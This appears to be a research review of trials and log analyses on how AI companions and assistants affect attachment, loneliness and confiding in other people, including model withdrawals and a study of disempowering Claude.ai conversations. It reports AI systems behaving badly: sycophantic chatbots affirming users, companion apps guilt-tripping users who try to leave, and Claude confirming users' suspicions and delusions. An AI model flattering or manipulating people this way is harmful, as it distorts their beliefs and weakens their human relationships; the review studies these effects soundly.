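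For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues recruited 110 people who had already chosen a companion on Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no designed personality. At first, people rated it differently from their own companion, but from the third week the two sets of ratings began to converge. People who already have an AI companion may need only a few conversations to start treating another chatbot similarly. But the study had no comparison group, so the ratings may have converged for other reasons, such as people settling into the same answers on a repeated questionnaire. Also, 26 of the 110 had dropped out by the fourth week, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more than those who left.

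### Does memory deepen attachment?

Kirk and colleagues compared AIs that remembered their users from one day to the next with AIs that started afresh each day. They found no difference in how engaging, likeable or helpful people considered the AI, or in people's psychosocial health, though people saw the AI with memory as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, examined personalisation more closely. It analysed 992 people who talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them. Participants rated both informed versions as much more personalised than the third.

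People's closeness to the AI and their sense of how intimate the conversations were nevertheless rose at about the same rate in all three groups, which suggests that repetition, more than personalisation, was responsible. The researchers also counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts people disclosed in their messages. Disclosures increased in every group but grew about 60% faster when the AI had memory. People whose AI remembered them may therefore have been telling it more without realising it. This evidence is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the difference in the average number of disclosures narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, users who want to know whether they have become more open with an assistant would do better to reread their earlier messages than to rely on their impression.

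The findings on memory conflict less than they first appear to. Neither trial found that memory made people like the AI more or feel closer to it. The trials did find effects on what people thought the AI was and how much they told it, which a study measuring only enjoyment or closeness would have missed.

Whether people feel remembered also depends on more than an agent's memory system. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students through ten daily five-minute conversations with a voice agent that could draw on all their earlier ones. Students who had enjoyed one session rated the agent's memory higher in the next, although the memory system stayed the same throughout. Feeling remembered predicted more comfort with personal subjects the following day, and was linked to enjoyment only through that comfort. One student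 stopped trying to build a relationship with the agent after it forgot their cat's name, and used it for speaking practice instead. The study had few students and no version without memory, so it can suggest how an agent's memory might affect people but can't estimate the size of the effect.

These trials lasted only five days or four weeks, so they also could not detect any effect of an AI remembering many months of interactions.

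The kind of personalisation may also affect people's other relationships. Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days of AI advice, people with the memory or uninformed version had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose AI used the questionnaire did not show the same decline, though they differed significantly from the uninformed group only in their comfort with asking experts. The researchers suggest that an AI that recites facts from a form feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. All three groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show that the AI caused the decline.

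## Trials on whether people turn to AI instead of other people

A person can grow attached to an AI and still see her friends as often as before. To learn whether an AI replaces other people, researchers also have to ask participants how much time they spend with others, whether they enjoy it, and who they would tell about a problem.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a kind of conversation. Some people received daily prompts about personal matters, others received impersonal prompts, and the rest could discuss whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

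They found no significant effects of the assigned mode or kind of conversation on these outcomes. An early version of the results included some differences between the groups, but they were tiny. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues examined a set of analyses in which the strongest difference was a beta of 0.05.

People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. They also socialised less and showed more problematic use. But the researchers did not assign anyone to longer or shorter use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more.

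The researchers tried to deal with this problem by adjusting for each person's starting score. Ophir and colleagues object that they should have analysed the change in people's scores rather than their final scores, but once a regression adjusts for the starting score, both methods give the same estimate for time spent with the chatbot. A short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, however, so the adjustment doesn't fully remove the initial differences between people. It also can't account for changes in people's lives during the month. If the woman with the strained marriage took part and her husband moved out in the second week, she would probably end the month lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

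OpenAI describes the links with heavy use as correlations and says they are not causal. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the MIT researchers, was also wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. To test whether it does, researchers would have to randomise how many minutes people use the chatbot. They would also need heavier use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the most active averaged less than 28. Heavy users matter because a small number of people account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations on ChatGPT, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

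The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Both changes might have happened without the chatbot, for instance because of the time of year or people paying more attention to their social lives. If using the chatbot had harmed all the groups equally, the trial would have found no differences between them. The trial can therefore compare ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether people would be better off not using it.

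### Whom people say they would talk to

Participants also said, before and after the month, whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how their answers changed.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose a human | Would choose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3 | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | −5.4 | +9.5 |
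| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they are probably percentage points. Participants answered yes or no to choosing an AI and, separately, to choosing a human, so each figure is probably the change in the share of yes answers. If 30% of people had said yes to AI at the start, a rise of 11.6 percentage points would bring the share to 41.6%, while a rise of 11.6% would bring it only to 33.5%.

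Participants could say yes to both questions. In the open-ended group, willingness to choose AI rose more than willingness to choose a human fell, which suggests that some people became willing to choose AI while remaining willing to choose a human.

The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, so the difference between the personal and non-personal groups is good evidence that talking about personal matters caused the shift. The result still deserves some caution because the survey also asked about several other scenarios, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance.

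The same trial showed no effect on loneliness, socialising or dependence, but those questionnaires asked about people's feelings and habits, while the new analysis concerns a choice they might make in the future. Someone who would now take a quarrel to ChatGPT may not have had a quarrel all month, and using it for five minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends. The trial stopped on day 28, so it can't show whether people's habits later changed to match their preferences.

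### One conversation with an AI or a stranger

A single conversation can also affect whom people say they would choose next. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

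Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because people became more likely to choose the kind of partner they had just talked to, whichever they had originally wanted.

Most of this gap seems to come from the conversations with people. The group sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that 68% of those assigned to an AI had chosen AI beforehand, as had 62% of those assigned to a person. The share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points after a chat with an AI and fell by about 17 after a chat with a stranger. This comparison is rough, because the first question was about the experience participants were about to share and the second was about a future one. Still, it suggests that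 an evening with a friend might change the woman's preference more than another evening with her assistant would.

Participants found the AI much more emotionally supportive than they had expected (effect size 0.91) and the strangers much less judgmental (1.02). However, those who had wanted to talk to a person got less emotional support from the stranger than they had hoped for. A friend who knew them or a trained counsellor might have done better.

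People rated the AI more highly than a human partner on empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen the AI. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, so people who had chosen it apparently experienced similar support as better. This makes a regular user's high opinion of her assistant harder to interpret, because part of it may come from having chosen the assistant.

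### How people stumble into confiding

Shi and colleagues argue that people seldom set out to get emotional support from an AI. They compare the way people come to rely on it to a friendship at work, which begins when one colleague mentions something personal during a shared task and the other responds warmly. Someone who asks an assistant to draft an apology to her husband may explain what the quarrel was about and how guilty she feels. If the assistant's reply is sympathetic, she may go straight to it the next time she feels guilty. Friends are often asleep or busy at such moments, and confiding in them risks embarrassment, which confiding in an AI seems not to.

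The argument matters because people who gradually start confiding in a work tool, unlike those who choose an AI companion, never decide to do so and have no obvious moment to ask whether they want to. Shi and colleagues also use the argument to call for rules that cover general-purpose assistants.

Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had first used an AI for something else. The analysis shows that people can move from other uses to companionship, but not how often they do, because people who used an assistant to draft emails and never confided in it would have no reason to join the community.

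The open-ended group in the ChatGPT trial provides a better test. Nobody asked these participants to discuss their feelings or told ChatGPT to offer emotional support, yet their preferences moved in the same direction as the personal group's. The non-personal group's preferences hardly moved. Impersonal use alone therefore seems to have little effect on whom people want to confide in, and the change seems to come when the conversation turns personal. But participants in the open-ended group knew they had to find something to say to a chatbot every day, which may have led them to personal subjects sooner than ordinary work would. Researchers could test this more closely by assigning people to use an assistant for their own work and recording when they first mention something private.

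### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how far a chatbot agreed with people, which the ChatGPT trial did not do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports their five studies with 3,075 US adults. The researchers instructed GPT-4o either to affirm the user's views and reasoning or to stay neutral and present several perspectives. Some studies also included a version that questioned the user's views.

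In the first study, people said emotional support and validation mattered much more to them when they talked to someone close than when they talked to an AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic version rated it higher on both than people who used the neutral version rated theirs, with effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.73. They did not rate its information or practical advice higher.

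In the third study, each of 592 participants named someone they would normally go to about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the two AIs. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand them (effect size 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were small, and they were larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

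To test the effects of repeated conversations, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, choosing from topics about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because agreement could do the most harm there, so the effects may be smaller when people discuss ordinary plans.

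By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group (an effect size of 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted throughout the study.

The sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. One possible reason for the lower satisfaction is that agreeing with people about their conflicts turns them against their friends. The researchers tested this in an additional study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This hints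 that the gap Cheng and colleagues found between people who read endorsement and people who read criticism may have come partly from the criticism, though their study measured a different judgement.

Ibrahim and colleagues favour another explanation, that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers randomised the AI's behaviour but not the gap, so something else may have caused both the narrower gap and the drop in satisfaction. If their explanation is right, participants came to expect more of friends whose behaviour had not changed, and shifting standards like this make AI's influence hard to judge.

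Feeling understood by the AI was the only reaction that grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues had found that this feeling faded over four weeks. The trials used different models and subjects, so it is not yet clear when the feeling grows and when it fades. Feeling understood did not improve emotional wellbeing in either trial.

All these differences come from comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. This comparison isolates the effect of agreement well, but it does not show how people would have felt about their friends after three weeks without any AI.

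In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often called its advice objective. Many participants therefore seem to have chosen to feel understood, knowing that other versions offered something else. But each conversation lasted only three turns, and nobody told participants what the three-week trial had found, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would want if they knew that the sycophantic AI might make their friends seem less satisfying.

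### Do people act on these preferences?

So far, the trials have measured changes in what people say more often than changes in what they do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not track behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues found a shift in whom people would ask for advice but no change in time spent with others. It is also easy to tick "AI" on a form, especially just after a pleasant chat.

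Time spent with others is also a crude measure of behavior. A woman might still see her sister every Sunday but no longer mention her marriage. A questionnaire about her social life would record no change, even though her sister would have lost the chance to disagree with her. To detect this, researchers could ask people each week about their most recent real problem, whom they told and in what order. They could also question people close to the participants, such as the sister in this example.

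*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people do, because it follows them over time. It links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing later, through less interaction with other people. The study didn't assign people to keep up their companionship, however, so something else could explain the link, as with the finding about heavy use of ChatGPT. For example, a person whose friends have moved away will see less of them, feel worse and perhaps talk to an AI more.

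On current evidence, a few weeks of personal conversation with an AI makes people more willing to confide in an AI and probably somewhat less willing to confide in other people. Researchers have mostly not measured whether people act on these preferences when something goes wrong.

### When a shift towards AI is a loss

A growing preference for AI is not in itself harmful. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments had underestimated how supportive an AI would be, so it was reasonable for them to think better of it afterwards. Some people have nobody to talk to at midnight, or only people who would mock them. If the woman's husband responds to every worry with contempt, it is sensible for her to take them elsewhere.

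The falling preference for people is harder to explain in the same way. Participants in the ChatGPT trial learned something about AI in those 28 days, but the conversations gave them no new evidence that their friends were poor listeners. They may have felt less need for a human listener once they had another option, which would also be reasonable, or they may have begun to compare their friends with an AI that is never tired or busy.

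UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend. New students are surrounded by people who also want friends, so texting a stranger may help older, more settled people less. But the result suggests that people lose little by talking to an AI instead of writing in a diary, and may miss out on something more helpful if they talk to it instead of calling a friend.

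She may find it hard to tell which of these she is doing. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people feel less lonely or more connected right after talking to an AI. Folk, another researcher quoted in the article, suggested that chatbots may be like "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing over time. Someone who decides whom to confide in by how she feels ten minutes later will tend to favour the AI. If her conversations with her sister then become less satisfying, she won't be able to tell from that feeling that the AI had a part in it, and she may conclude that her sister has become harder to talk to.

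## What happens when people stop or lose access

If the woman with the strained marriage suspects that her assistant has made her sister seem harder to talk to, she could stop using it for a few weeks and see whether their conversations improve. Trials that introduce people to an AI can't answer her question, because they show how an influence begins and mostly end when access does. In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign some existing users of a technology to go without it for a set time. An effect should fade during the break if it depends on continued use and remain if it has become self-sustaining.

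Researchers who recruit existing users rarely know what those people were like before they started using AI. If people feel better during a break, stopping helps, but they may still not be as they would have been without AI. If nothing changes, the AI may never have affected them, or it may have had an effect that a few weeks without it cannot undo.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break instead of none, partly so that participants would be less likely to guess the expected result and answer accordingly.

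A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it ended |
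|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Feeling competent | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
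| Time spent working | No significant difference | Not measured |

The drop in loneliness is half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. In daily questionnaires, the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people than the one-day group did, and the difference grew over the two weeks.

When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 42% of responses described improvement, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. In about 8% of responses, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Others mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversations.

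These answers suggest how using AI for practical tasks could leave people with less company, even if they never confide in it. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, impersonal conversations hardly changed whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters. But someone who still prefers to confide in her sister might call her less often because she no longer needs to ask how long to roast a chicken.

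Compared with the one-day group, the break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer than among newer users. Daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. Long-term users' larger benefit from stopping is evidence against the idea that long use makes the effect on loneliness irreversible. However, the researchers could not randomise how long ago people had opened an account, and early adopters may differ from newer users in age, work or social life.

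### After the break

Two weeks after the break ended, when participants were free to use AI again, 442 of them answered another survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 compared with 0.10 earlier. The benefit may not have grown, though, because fewer people answered and the researchers used a different statistical comparison.

The 14-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous, although the groups had not differed on either measure when the break ended. Perhaps people gained confidence from having managed without AI and noticed it only once they had a choice again. The difference in autonomy may also have arisen by chance, since it was right at the threshold of significance after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Participants reported feeling more competent, but nobody gave them a task to do unaided, so the survey can't show whether they had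 recovered any skill.

Participants in the 14-day group reported spending less time with AI than the other group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. These estimates were imprecise, so a real reduction remains possible. Or people may have believed they had cut down when they had mostly gone back to their old habits.

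If participants had gone back to their earlier use of AI, reduced use can't explain why they were still less lonely. Something that began during the break, such as a habit of asking a colleague first, must have lasted. This would be a helpful form of path dependence, but the follow-up can't confirm it because it didn't measure how often participants saw other people.

### How dropout, payment and selection affect the results

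By the end of the break, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. At the follow-up, 76% of the original 14-day group and 66% of the original one-day group answered. Random assignment makes groups alike only at the start. The difference between them was only 0.10, so it would not take many contented people leaving the one-day group to make the longer break look beneficial. The researchers reweighted the results at the end of the break to account for who had left and got similar estimates, but reweighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure.

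Payment probably explains much of the uneven dropout. Participants received an $80 bonus for complying with the 14-day break and $5.71 for the one-day break. The extra money might also have cheered people up or made them feel obliged to report benefits. If so, their emotional state and general wellbeing should probably have improved too, but neither did. The researchers' funding included a grant from OpenAI, which had no role in the design or analysis.

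Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. A count of the people someone spoke to that day is more reliable than a rating of how satisfying their friendships are.

Of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% had fully complied, so total abstinence might have had a somewhat larger effect. The trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3, and the effects it found were smaller, so their exact size is uncertain.

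The most serious limitation is that people qualified only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on an assistant for comfort every night might refuse, or ask for far more. The results are therefore good evidence about willing people who use AI mainly for practical tasks, but weak evidence about people who would struggle to stop.

### When a company changes or removes the AI

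The people in the trial agreed to stop, knew when the break would end, and could return to the same assistant afterward. Users have none of these assurances when a company alters or withdraws their AI.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, with GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Among posts that expressed losing an attachment, about 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

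These figures are proportions of posts, not of people, and upset users may post more. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are a self-selected group and that their language is not a clinical assessment.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* tested whether such reactions were more than disappointment by asking Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet, a car, a favourite app and other things. Users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the rest, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. Replika users also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Findings about grief for a companion may therefore not apply to most users of general-purpose assistants.

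In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 occasions when a company changed or ended an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for mood shifts unrelated to the change.

Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and the language of grief became more intense. Expressions of suicidal thoughts, loneliness, stress and depression increased more when a change removed something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or intimate conversation. In 22 of the 30 cases, the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

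The software classified these posts using words and short phrases it had learned from other forums. It could misclassify talk of a companion's "death" as something more serious, so the results are better evidence of a change in language than of how many people were in danger. The 14-day window was also too short to show whether the distress lasted for months.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the protests in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, put this at an estimated 800,000 people.

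Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o during the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as creative work, with some posts doing both. One user who had named the model Hugh wished for a chance to say goodbye.

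Many people also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Some of the outcry was therefore a complaint about the company's behavior, which is not a sign of dependence. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who hope to change a company's mind have a reason to describe their loss in the strongest terms.

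*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the same hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February and then gradually declined. The decline might mean people recovered, but they could also have moved to another model or given up on a failed protest.

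### Users cut off in China

On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules on emotionally engaging AI took effect, and two large services removed their companion features. Alibaba's Qwen shut its feature down at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports that some users tried to rebuild their partners by uploading old chats to other apps.

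Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two women who lost characters on Doubao. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, sometimes talked to hers for more than five hours a day. She says it pulled her out of self-doubt, and she compared the shutdown to a breakup. Chen modelled her character on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The article calls her use an addiction that made her cling to the past. After the shutdown, she moved her data to Doubao's sister app and paid to create another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same. She said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

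### Telling grief from dependence

Both women were distressed, which can be a sign of emotional dependence. But people also grieve for friends and pets because they valued them, and we don't treat their grief as proof of an unhealthy attachment. To call the women's distress dependence, we would need to know more, such as whether they had neglected other sources of support, whether they could still work and sleep, and whether they kept going back to the AI after concluding that it harmed them.

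On this evidence, Chen's case looks more like dependence, because she kept seeking out a character that had apparently made it harder for her to move on. Li's five hours a day are a reason to ask what she had stopped doing, but we can't infer that from her sadness.

A person can also grieve for an AI after freely deciding to leave it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who had role-played as a prince with a female knight. He noticed that he was spending more and more time in that world, and uninstalled the app for the sake of his family. "Now I feel empty", he wrote.

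Guilt can also keep people from leaving. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, for example by having the companion protest that it existed only for them. Someone who stays because she feels sorry for a character may not need it for comfort.

Bye and Kuhlmann argue that commentators wrongly treated users' accounts of losing GPT-4o as symptoms of dependency rather than as testimony about a real loss. They add that some people, including some neurodivergent and traumatised users, may have no human company to go back to. Their distress may then reflect the absence of alternatives more than any special hold the AI had over them. This is a fair objection to diagnosing people from their posts. But such testimony has the same weakness as a contented user's approval, so it can't settle whether the attachment was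 good for the user.

How the relationship ends also seems to matter. In posts from five Reddit communities, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. People who thought a change to their companion could be undone often got stuck trying to restore it. Those who chose to leave may already have been ready to, so the posts can't show that choosing caused the closure. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a sudden shutdown would have the same benefits as the agreed break in the deactivation trial.

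### Which effects have reversed

The best evidence of reversal concerns contact with other people. Within 14 days of giving up AI, participants in the deactivation trial saw others more often and felt slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later. This result bears mainly on one way an AI's influence could become hard to reverse, the weakening of alternatives. These participants evidently still had friends and colleagues to turn to. The result might be different for someone who has left her husband or not rung her sister for two years.

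Researchers know less about how feelings about a lost companion change over time. They have recorded distress in the first 14 to 30 days, but a count of posts can't show when a particular person stopped grieving or whether she turned to other people afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to question the same users for months after a shutdown, ideally starting before it.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people's beliefs change back, whether they return to their earlier standards for a friend or a husband, or whether they regain the ability to work unaided. The figures on endoscopists show a loss of skill, but not whether practice restores it. The autocomplete experiments found that opinions stayed shifted after people learned of the AI's bias, but this does not show whether opinions would shift back after weeks away from the AI.

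The woman could therefore learn from a two-week break whether she rings her sister more often without the assistant. She would be less likely to learn whether a year of sympathetic replies had changed her view of her husband. That view might not soften in two weeks, and if it stayed the same, she could not tell whether the assistant had never affected it or had changed it permanently.

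## What records of real conversations show

If the woman can't tell from a two-week break whether a year of sympathetic replies changed her view of her husband, she could reread the conversations. They would show what she asked and what the assistant told her, even if she now remembers it differently. AI companies hold such records for millions of people, who chose their own subjects and weren't paid to take part in a trial. But nobody randomly assigned these people to different conditions, so the records are better evidence of what people and assistants say to each other than of the assistants' effects.

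### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to look for situational disempowerment. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not match those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

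The paper illustrates this with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

- *Reality distortion*: an assistant leads them to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- *Value judgement distortion*: they know the facts, but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment.
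- *Action distortion*: they know about the forest and want to protect it but, being short of time, ask an AI to write their public comment, which fails to express their position.

The definition applies equally to both sides of the dispute. An assistant that talked a committed supporter of development into environmentalism could distort their values just as much. Losing a skill meets the definition only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

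Applying this definition requires knowing what a person values, which a transcript seldom reveals. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment possible. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their illness. This creates potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest. Similarly, a woman who asks an assistant every night whether her husband was in the wrong creates potential for disempowerment even if the assistant's answers are fair.

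### How often the classifiers found it

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened the 1.5 million conversations and discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for each form of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely and described what had happened in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups, not the conversations themselves.

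The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last four rows are the conditions that might make disempowerment more likely.

| What the classifier rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
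| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI to function | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

A conversation might have "mild" reality distortion potential if Claude let a mistaken statistic pass, and "severe" potential if Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. Severe cases of each form occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would still have severe potential for reality distortion.

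These averages describe the woman's conversations poorly because about 40% of the sample involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was rare. Such potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture.

The exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's on all seven scales. The ratings were identical 74% of the time and within one level of each other 96% of the time, but one level can be the difference between mild and moderate. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the test can't show how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary conversation.

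When events are rare, a few false alarms can make up most of the reported cases. Suppose that only 10 conversations in 100,000 really had severe potential for reality distortion, and that the classifier caught all of them but wrongly flagged 66 others. It would report 76 in 100,000, the published rate, and most of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point by comparing its measurements to tests for a rare disease. In a separate check, there were errors in the other direction, with the small model discarding about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

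The classifier also couldn't verify most personal claims. Its instructions were to count confident statements about someone else's thoughts or motives as reality distortion, since an assistant can't know them. If Claude told the woman that her husband was definitely trying to punish her, the classifier should flag the reply even if he was. For such claims, the rates measure unjustified confidence more than error. The rates also have no human benchmark, because nobody has rated a comparable set of private conversations between people.

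### Most users asked for a verdict

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, Claude most often contributed through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. Typically, a user offered a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated, much as formal models of sycophancy predict. In some severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" about supposed plots involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies.

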